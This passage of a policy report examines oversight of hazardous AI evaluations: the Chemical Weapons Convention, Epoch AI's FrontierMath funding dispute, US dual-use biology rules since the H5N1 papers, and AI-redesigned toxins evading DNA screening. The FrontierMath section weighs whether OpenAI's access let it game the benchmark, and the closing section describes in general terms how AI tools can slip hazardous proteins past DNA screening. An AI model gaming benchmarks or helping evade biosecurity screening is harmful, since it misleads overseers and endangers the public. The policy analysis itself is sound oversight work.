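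Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on chemical weapons risk as "Limited", partly because its knowledge was no greater than that of comparable open models. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge how much risk one more release adds, but it cannot show whether the models already available are safe. If every company relied on it, the overall risk could grow through a series of releases that each seemed to add little.

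### What the Chemical Weapons Convention adds

Unlike the other fields, chemistry has the advantage of a treaty with its own inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Almost every country has joined, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

The treaty lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. Governments must declare sites that make or handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit many of the sites to check. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if it isn't on a schedule, such as a new molecule from a drug-design model.

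None of this covers what an evaluator should do with a test result. Suppose a company discovers that its model can correctly plan most of the steps needed to make a scheduled chemical. Nobody has made anything, so there is no quantity to declare and no plant to inspect. The treaty places its duties on governments, and it does not require the company to tell the OPCW. Countries must apply the ban to people and companies under their control, so a company that knowingly helped someone build a chemical weapon would be breaking the law. But the ban does not determine who may see the test questions or whether the score should be public.

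Even the toughest inspections would probably miss such a result. One member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but the rules allow the inspected side to log off its computers to protect sensitive information. That made sense when governments negotiated the treaty in the early 1990s and expected inspectors to look for chemicals, but it would make an AI model very hard to inspect.

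The OPCW also promotes the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a 2015 set of principles for responsible chemistry. Urbina and colleagues suggested that AI drug-discovery companies draw on them for a code of conduct. The guidelines are voluntary, and too general to settle a dispute between an evaluator and a company over a particular paper.

More recently, the OPCW has begun to consider AI. Its first discussions focused on how AI could help with its own work, according to OPCW (2025). The campaign group AiXist Consortium (2025) lists an expert meeting in April 2024 with Google DeepMind, IBM, Accenture and academic institutions. That October, the OPCW and Morocco held a global conference in Rabat on the opportunities and risks of AI. A temporary working group began its mandate on 1 January 2025, and its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), followed in March 2026.

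The group's terms of reference cover new capabilities, governance, signs of misuse and tools for the organisation (OPCW, 2026). One of its four subgroups studied the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals, the subject closest to hazardous capability evaluation. The other three worked on data and on simulation and training. The group's members can advise the OPCW, but they cannot make a company share a test result or stop it from publishing one.

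The OPCW could still do more without a new treaty. It already tests laboratories by sending them samples with undisclosed contents and grading their analyses, and it relies on those that do well to analyse samples from real inspections. Spiez and Lawrence Livermore have both done this work. Laboratories like these could keep a private set of chemistry questions, run them on any model whose developer agreed, and publish the scores. Chemistry would then have a test whose questions are not already public, and outsiders would know who held it and how to contact them. The questions would have to stay with the laboratories, because the OPCW's members include governments that other members accuse of using chemical weapons.

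## FrontierMath: a benchmark whose funder was disclosed late

In 2024 more than 60 mathematicians wrote questions for FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work and would get most of the answers. FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics rather than a hazardous ability, but it is a well-documented case of a conflict of interest in a benchmark that outside academics wrote for an AI company. A company could commission biology questions on the same terms.

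### From the first paper to the apology

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. Contributors had signed agreements to keep the questions confidential, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or use common online editors. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, acknowledged the company's support. A few hours later OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems.

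According to Fortune (2025), the protest began with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch contractor on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay private and only Epoch to run the test. Commenters thought that some mathematicians would have refused to work for an AI company, and that others might have asked for more money, since people often accept less from a non-profit.

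Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who was paying or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, but not which one. He said Epoch should have refused to sign unless it was free to tell them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then described a somewhat looser contract. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 launch. But the contract had never barred Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI therefore bears much of the blame for the public silence, though Epoch could have told every contributor this most important fact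 before they started.

### Which problems OpenAI could see

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could read the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

The held-out set was meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently. Besiroglu described it in an apology as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch had not finished it, and OpenAI was going to receive the 50 questions, though not the solutions. A company with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

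Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Several readers urged him to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing.

A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing dozens of experimental models and keeping the designs that score best. Some commenters objected to this more than to any cheating, because they thought contributors had hoped to warn of dangerous progress and might instead have helped to speed it up. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied both uses, saying the data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 in any way.

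### What the later scores showed

Epoch later expanded the benchmark, labeling the original problems Tiers 1–3 and a harder group Tier 4. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds both the problems and the solutions for the other 20, which is a better safeguard than the one Epoch planned in January 2025.

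Two of Epoch's newsletters, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, compare OpenAI's results on the two kinds of problem:

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

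A model that had memorised solutions should do better in the first column. On Tier 4 both models did much worse in that column, and Epoch saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results. On Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the direction memorisation would predict, but it is not statistically significant. With only 53 solutions withheld, the gap would have had to be about 15 percentage points to be significant.

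The Tier 4 results are reassuring, but less so than they look, because the withheld problems may be easier, which could mask a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI can access. A stronger check would be to run the same comparison on models from companies that have never seen any of the problems. If those models showed the same gap, it would be due to the problems rather than OpenAI's access.

None of this tests o3, the model the dispute began over. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's own o3 runs. Epoch's results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing power or a different set of problems. One LessWrong commenter noted that work on the dataset began only around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to exploit it before December. Cheating on o3 therefore seems unlikely, but later scores cannot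 rule it out.

OpenAI's exclusive access now has little effect on how models rank. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the revised benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported 98% on Tier 4.

Exclusive access may have done more harm by limiting scrutiny. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that the June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch found them in an audit about a year and a half after the launch. Unlike Berkeley with CyberGym, Epoch would have needed OpenAI's consent to open its problems to outside critics.

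### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make that information public. It has since become more open. When xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, Epoch disclosed both, said it had signed no confidentiality agreement, and published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

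Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, also has different terms. Schmidt Sciences supported the work with a grant. The problems have not been solved by any mathematician, so there are no answers to leak. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, so AI companies may still become important customers, but it promises to offer access uniformly and never exclusively so that none can buy an advantage over the others.

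### The federal conflict rule applied to FrontierMath

American health researchers work under a more formal system, 42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F. This regulation applies to institutions that receive research money from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. It did not apply to FrontierMath, but it helps show what an ordinary conflict policy would have achieved.

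The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018) requires researchers to disclose "significant financial interests" related to their professional responsibilities, including those of a spouse or dependent children. For a publicly traded company, an interest is significant if the past year's pay and the current value of any shares together exceed $5,000. For a private company, it is significant if pay exceeds $5,000 or if they hold any shares. Income from patents and copyrights also counts.

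Researchers disclose these interests to an official at their own institution, not directly to the public. The official decides whether an interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If it could, under the current text on eCFR, the institution must write a plan to manage the conflict and report to the funder. Managing a conflict can mean reducing or removing it.

This system would have required an Epoch researcher to disclose OpenAI shares or $6,000 in consulting income from the company. Nobody in the dispute alleged such ties. OpenAI's money went to Epoch, and the rule excludes the salary researchers receive from their own institution, so every member of Epoch's staff could have completed the form truthfully without mentioning OpenAI.

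The rule would have done little for the mathematicians either. Epoch had advertised $300 to $1,000 per problem, so someone who wrote four problems would have stayed below the threshold. A professor who wrote ten might have had to disclose the payment to a university, but would have named Epoch as the payer. The rule requires researchers to report to their institution, but Epoch already knew who the funder was, and the mathematicians needed to be told.

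The Energy Department's interim policy comes closer because it also covers organisational conflicts of interest, as a comparison by COGR shows. A university openness policy like Stanford's would have worked better still. Stanford refuses research contracts that bar it from naming the sponsor, so it could not have accepted Epoch's terms.

### Free access, credits, jobs and shares

The health rule defines a financial interest as anything of monetary value, even if that value is hard to establish. In principle, this includes free model access and computing credits. But researchers must decide whether a benefit exceeds $5,000, which is hard for access to an unreleased model because it has no market price. If the company gives the access or credits to the institution, they may not count as the researcher's interest.

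These benefits can matter more than a fee. Epoch tested GPT-5.4 before its release, which let it publish a record score as news.

The rule already has a sensible way to handle benefits that are hard to price. Researchers must report any trip a company pays for, whatever its value, and give the sponsor, purpose, destination and length. Evaluators could report model access the same way, stating which model they had, for how long, what free credits they received and whether other groups got the same offer. Readers could then judge the benefit without a made-up price.

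Future jobs are harder to cover. The rule counts pay from the previous 12 months, so it misses a researcher who hopes to join the company next spring. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this problem to that of regulators who later work for firms they oversaw. A long ban on such moves would discourage people from becoming evaluators in a field that has too few. METR's approach of disclosing job discussions and having a colleague review the work seems more practical, but it depends on staff reporting those discussions when they begin.

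Shares are easier to see, but Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators who come from AI companies may be unable to sell theirs for some time. The health rule would require them to disclose even one share in a private company. If the company later joined a stock exchange, a holding worth $4,000 could fall below the disclosure threshold, although its value would be just as sensitive to bad news. It is simpler to keep anyone with shares off the work, which is the standard Kalkar and colleagues endorse.

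### Remedies and their weaknesses

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and disclosure before the mathematicians agreed to contribute would have prevented most of the anger over FrontierMath. However, a secrecy clause can forbid disclosure, and disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest. One LessWrong commenter suggested asking evaluators whether they have any undisclosed funder and letting them answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". Even "can't reply" would have warned contributors. A stronger remedy is for evaluators to refuse any contract that requires them to hide the sponsor's name or its access to the test.

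A held-out set can reveal memorised answers, which disclosure cannot. But it cannot show that a company used the benchmark to choose between designs, because a model that has really improved will also do better on the held-out questions. The set also needs to be large and as difficult as the shared one, which is expensive when each question takes a specialist days to write.

Pooled funding would change how evaluators are paid. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it made its agreement with OpenAI, so a shortage of neutral money was probably part of the problem. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million apiece. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Such a non-profit would have had little reason to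 give one company the solutions to a shared benchmark.

But the companies would still have a common interest in lenient testing, and they could threaten to stop contributing. They might also exert influence through the pooled fund's governance, as they could have through the Active Site trial's advisory board. Each company would still decide who could test its unreleased models, unless the fund required members to grant access.

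If a regulator assigned evaluators, a company could not choose a friendly one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes proposals for an official list of auditors with rotating assignments, and for a legal right to publish critical findings. Rotation would make it harder for an evaluator to grow dependent on one company, but it would also lose some of the knowledge an evaluator gains by testing several generations of that company's models.

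The larger difficulty is finding enough evaluators for the list. Ziosi and colleagues point out that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous evaluations, and many of those already have ties to the companies. A regulator would also need legal power to make companies cooperate, and enough independence to resist political pressure when assigning evaluators. It could start smaller by appointing a second evaluator to repeat part of the first one's work on the most dangerous capabilities. That would take fewer specialists than replacing every existing arrangement, and a company that had picked a lenient evaluator would risk having that evaluator's findings publicly contradicted.

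## Review of dual-use biology, from the 2011 influenza papers to today

In October 2011 the US government asked a committee of outside experts whether two papers on bird flu were too dangerous to publish. Apart from the Active Site trial, hardly any AI evaluation is known to have had this kind of review. The dispute over the papers led to a series of US rules on dual-use biology, the latest from July 2026.

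### Two papers about ferrets

The papers concerned H5N1, an influenza virus that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each led a team that altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for influenza in humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

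The committee was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes how eight members received the papers by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board's 22 voting members soon joined the review, which took five and a half weeks. The board agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

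The members explained their reasons in an article, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints along with the official statements. They considered the potential for public harm unusually large and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

The advice was not binding. The government passed it on to the authors and the journals, who held the papers back voluntarily. In January 2012 the two teams and other influenza researchers also agreed to stop certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days.

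### Why vetted access failed

The board had meant for some people to see the details. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating could use the list of mutations to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. According to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a National Public Radio report, the government had led board members to believe that it could share the full papers with people who needed them. In December 2011 officials promised to try to build a secure system for this.

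The World Health Organization (WHO) examined the idea in February 2012, at a meeting of 22 people in Geneva that included the researchers and representatives of affected countries. Restricting access would have required someone to decide who qualified, run the system, and get the details to laboratories worldwide without a leak, and the participants concluded that nobody could set this up quickly enough. They also doubted that cutting details from the papers would hide much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

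Export law made the plan harder to carry out. Once the two teams agreed to limit access, their work no longer qualified for the fundamental research exclusion. American and Dutch export controls both applied, and the scientists could no longer freely discuss their results with colleagues abroad. Even at the board's second meeting, foreign experts needed to be covered by special export licences to read the papers. These experts saw only paper copies, which they had to hand back.

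By agreeing to restrict the papers for safety, the researchers made it illegal to share them freely with the people the plan was supposed to help. By late March, officials had told the board that it was impossible to set up a system for sharing the papers with only some people, which left full publication or none as the only options.

The government was trying to design a system for vetted access when the two papers were already finished and the public was already worried. Its failure reflects a lack of preparation more than it shows that vetted access cannot work. Participants in the WHO meeting and the board both thought future cases might need such a system, and a team studying AI-designed proteins eventually set one up in the Paraphrase Project.

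### The board's second decision

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on each side.

The majority thought neither paper would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New, unpublished data from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health and might stop cooperating.

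The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus. The virus spread between ferrets and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used milder strains. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance much, since wild viruses might evolve differently and existing systems were too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

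The experts disagreed partly about values, but mainly about the factual question of how dangerous the virus was. All eighteen had the full paper, a chance to question its author and a classified briefing, and they still could not agree. AI evaluators judging whether a chatbot's answer is hazardous should probably expect similar disagreements.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted to publish only one of the papers, later criticised the review (The Scientist, *Flu Review Criticized*). NIH denied trying to influence the outcome (660 City News, *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*, 2012). It is hard to tell how much the revisions swayed members and how much the loss of the vetted-access option did. In December the board could recommend a compromise, but in March, without that option, a member who thought health officials needed the details had to vote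 to give them to everybody.

The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed the agreement of the Dutch government, which had been surprised by the American debate and saw an export licence as its only way to intervene, according to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. The government wanted to act before Fouchier formally submitted the revised paper. Once he had submitted it, Fouchier told National Public Radio, *Science* would have a constitutional right to publish it.

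Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence, arguing that the work was exempt because it was basic research. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that a Dutch official warned of up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Fouchier then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the export licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling in summer 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the lower court should never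 have heard the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence. His compliance meant that he could not get a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

### American rules from 2012 to 2024

The board had argued that reviewers should identify dangerous work well before a paper is ready to print. The US government released its first policy based on that principle on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began. It has since replaced or extended the rules several times.

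| Rule | What triggers review | Who decides | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven listed effects | The federal funding agency | At the proposal and in progress reports | Loss of the grant |
| 2014 policy | The same agents and effects | A committee at the institution, with the funder approving its safety plan | Before and during the work | Loss of current or future federal funding |
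| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | The funder, on advice from a health department committee | Before funding | Refusal of the grant, or conditions on it |
| May 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, or enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | The institution and the funder, with a department committee for the riskiest work | Before funding, then in regular reports | Loss of current or future federal funding |
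| May 2025 executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Funding agencies, on White House instructions | At once, including work in progress | Up to five years without federal life-science funding |
| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent, one of seven effects and serious consequences for society | The funder, on advice from a single federal review body | Before funding and throughout the work | The same, with possible liability for false claims |

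The 2012 policy defined dual-use research of concern as work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a serious, widespread threat. But officials looked for it only among projects that worked on one of 15 agents, including Ebola virus, plague bacteria and highly pathogenic bird flu, and that did one of seven things, such as making the agent more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to treatment.

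If an agency found such a project, it could ask for changes to the experiment or agree with the researchers on how to publish. If those measures weren't enough, it could request voluntary cuts to the paper, classify the research or end the funding. According to a footnote, restricting publication might make the research subject to export controls, as the H5N1 teams had just discovered.

The 2014 policy moved much of the review work to universities. Researchers had to flag their own projects, and a committee at their institution judged the risk and drafted a safety plan. If an institution received federal money for life sciences, the policy covered its work on the listed agents, including projects funded by others.

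The 2017 framework dealt with experiments like Fouchier's. A committee in the health department advised on whether to fund work that might make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. Only a handful of projects ever reached the committee. The framework also ended a three-year pause in federal funding for certain influenza and coronavirus experiments. Klotz and Koblentz, two arms control specialists, thought its principles were reasonable but the review process could be stronger.

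The COVID-19 pandemic exposed a gap in this approach, because the virus kills a small share of those it infects but spreads extremely well. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that the NSABB therefore proposed reviewing more than just pathogens with a high fatality rate. The board also discussed software that could be used to work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

The May 2024 policy combined the two systems. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it covered more research than the old rules but less than an earlier draft, which many scientists had opposed. Category 1 was dual-use research of concern, and Category 2 was work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Category 2 work funded by NIH also needed approval from a health department committee. NIH planned to require reports every year on Category 1 projects and every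 six months on Category 2 projects, according to COGR.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long pressed for stricter control, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

### The 2025 order and the policy that followed

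The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for the policy to be replaced within 120 days and for "dangerous gain-of-function" research to stop in the meantime. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, such as the ability to infect a new host.

NIH carried out the order in June 2025 through its *Implementation Update* (2025). According to a University of Maine summary, NIH ended support for such projects in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspended all others until the new policy was in place.

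The United States Government (2026) took more than 14 months to issue the new policy, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced all four earlier policies on 20 July 2026. Its list of seven effects is almost word for word the 2012 list. Under the 2012 policy, those effects led only to a review, and only for 15 agents. The new policy bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of them, in any agent capable of causing harm, if serious consequences for society could follow. The ban explicitly includes making mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

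Research that only might have one of these effects is called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies can still fund it after a review. For example, a virologist who wants to study how a bird virus attaches to human cells must state in writing, before applying for a grant, whether the work could make the virus more dangerous in one of the seven ways. If it might, the virologist and a university committee of at least five experts write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies that the application is truthful.

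If the agency is interested, the university prepares a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become the forbidden kind. A single federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, and the agency decides. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous during the work, the virologist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

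A violation can cost a researcher or institution its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science funding. Agencies are also supposed to state in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from someone who knowingly misleads it.

The system is not yet working. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the policy to researchers on 28 July. Agencies had 120 days from 20 July, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. A list of regulatory changes from Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, updated on 24 November, includes no such guidance from NIH, and the suspended projects remained on hold. Elsewhere, the policy allows 180 days for implementation guidance, so some agencies may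 be working towards January 2027.

### Critics who want less control and critics who want more

Many microbiologists think the new policy goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the restrictions to make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invest in safe facilities and training.

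The suspended projects give this complaint some support. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the American debate, 40 projects were still on hold in September, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Officials had also stopped some antibody research that did not directly involve a pathogen.

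Supporters and opponents both complain of vagueness. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that scientists had already called the 2025 order vague and too broad. Lipsitch, who had cautiously welcomed the order, thinks the 2026 policy could prove either too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Under the new policy, research has the "potential" for a dangerous effect if experts would expect that effect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which one virologist might take to mean 1% and another 20%. The 2012 policy exempted experiments that interfered with immunity if there was a good clinical or agricultural reason. The new list replaces that exemption with advice in a footnote to weigh the benefits for medicines and vaccines. A vaccine researcher would have known fairly well which experiments the old policy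 covered, but will have to wait for NIH's guidance to know which ones the new policy covers.

Other critics think scientists have had too much freedom to judge themselves. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, sued NIH for documents about one of its review committees. The group's article, *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, describes one committee member reasoning that an experiment should be acceptable if it changed just one gene. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research, told the group that the documents showed why past policies had failed. A few emails aren't enough to establish how carefully the committee usually worked, but outsiders would not have seen them without the lawsuit.

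The new policy responds to some of this. The federal review body must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, and it may audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. But review still starts with researchers judging their own work, and a committee at their own university, which also wants the grant, checks the projects they flag. The federal body is officially an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it, so it is hardly independent of the government, though it may be independent of the researchers.

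The heavy penalties could encourage researchers to report doubtful cases, but could just as easily encourage them to avoid the subject, because failing to recognise a problem can leave them without funding for five years.

The rules have also been slow to change. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that policy seldom moves as fast as science and that oversight therefore needs to be flexible (Wolinetz 2024). Nearly six years passed between the second vote on the H5N1 papers and the 2017 framework for funding similar work, while an AI company may release several models in one year.

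### Do the rules cover AI evaluations?

Almost no AI evaluations fall under US policy on dual-use research. The 2012 definition of such research emphasizes knowledge that someone could misapply, so it would fit many AI evaluations well. But the 2012 policy applied only to work involving 15 listed agents and seven listed effects. A chatbot's answer about plague, for example, doesn't make plague bacteria more dangerous. The 2024 policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent.

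The 2026 policy explicitly exempts purely computational research, which "is not prohibited" even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, for AI, the White House chose to set up a group to monitor developments instead of banning funding for risky uses.

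The policy would not have stopped a federal agency from funding Reflection AI's test of novices' plans for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. But no agency could fund carrying out one of those plans, because that would mean recreating an extinct pathogen, the seventh effect on the list. Similarly, a federally funded team could ask an AI model for mutations that would make a virus spread more easily and score its answer, but could not make the virus to check whether the answer was right.

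Limiting the policy to research with biological agents is sensible for laboratory safety, because a file cannot infect anyone, but less sensible for information. In 2011 the board's main worry was that a reader could use the papers to make the virus, and a design produced by an AI model might carry the same risk before anyone had tested it. The policy counts an information hazard among the serious consequences it aims to prevent, but it does not cover a design made without a biological agent. An evaluator who got a convincing design from a model would therefore have to decide alone, or with the company, whether to publish it.

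The policy does little to control publication even for the research it covers. A safety plan may include warning a journal before submitting a paper and managing how information is shared. The policy also suggests that editors "could consider" a stricter review. It doesn't give the federal review body power over a finished paper, so if a researcher like Fouchier got an unexpected result, officials might be in much the same position as in 2011.

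Private money creates another gap. A university with federal life-science funding must report dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder each year, whoever paid for it. An organisation without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although not doing so may count against it if it later applies for federal money. The United States Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would need a new law, and an interagency group is to explore the options.

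The policy would not have applied to the Active Site trial, which was privately funded and used low-risk materials. Researchers who repeated the Los Alamos pilot with federal money today would have to check it against the policy's definitions, but it would almost certainly pass.

Screening DNA orders might catch some dangerous designs before they are made in a laboratory. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, Nextgov reported. NIH-funded researchers must buy from suppliers that follow the national screening policy by July 2027, according to Harvard Medical School. Screening would help against someone trying to build a virus, but it has no bearing on whether an evaluator should publish the design.

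### The WHO framework and capabilities of concern

The World Health Organization's 2022 *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* is broader than the American rules. It covers laboratory safety, security and dual-use research together, and addresses funders, publishers and companies as well as governments and scientists. It recommends considering the risks at every stage, from the first idea to publication. That makes it a better fit for AI evaluations, but it is voluntary, so a company could endorse it without giving anyone the power to review a test result.

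In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators can draw on decades of experience with dual-use research to decide which abilities to look for in AI models. They focus mainly on models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, which can design or predict biological molecules in ways that a chatbot may not. Regulators have long worried about experiments that help a pathogen spread or escape immunity, so evaluators could test whether a model makes such changes easier to design.

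Pannu and colleagues would prioritize testing for abilities that could lead to pandemic-scale harm, and would test before a model's release, while its developer can still add safeguards. This follows the NSABB's lesson from the H5N1 papers, that reviewers should find the danger before the work is finished and ready to share. Testing before release matters even more for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

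A list of abilities is also easier to apply than a general instruction to avoid dangerous research. For example, an evaluator can test whether a model predicts which mutations help a virus evade antibodies. However, the developer still has to decide what score is too high, and the evaluator has to decide how much of the result to publish. The evaluator also faces the difficulty that divided the NSABB over Fouchier's virus, because confirming a model's prediction may require making the dangerous virus.

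## The Paraphrase Project: hazardous data held by a third party

In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study showing that AI tools could disguise toxins so that the software that checks DNA orders would miss them. With the journal's agreement, the Microsoft-led team left out the most hazardous data and code and gave them to a non-profit in Geneva, which decides who may see them. The team took at least a year and a half to work out what to share and how. The US government had failed to set up this kind of controlled access for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

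### A gap in DNA screening

A biologist who wants to study a protein can order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Before filling an order, the company checks who the customer is and whether the DNA could make something dangerous. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of these companies, said on a Microsoft podcast that the industry has accepted this responsibility since at least 2010. He also chairs the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, through which more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries develop screening practices together.

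Screening software has mostly looked for resemblance to known toxins and viruses. AI tools for designing proteins weaken that check because they can rewrite a protein so it looks unfamiliar but may still do the same thing. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

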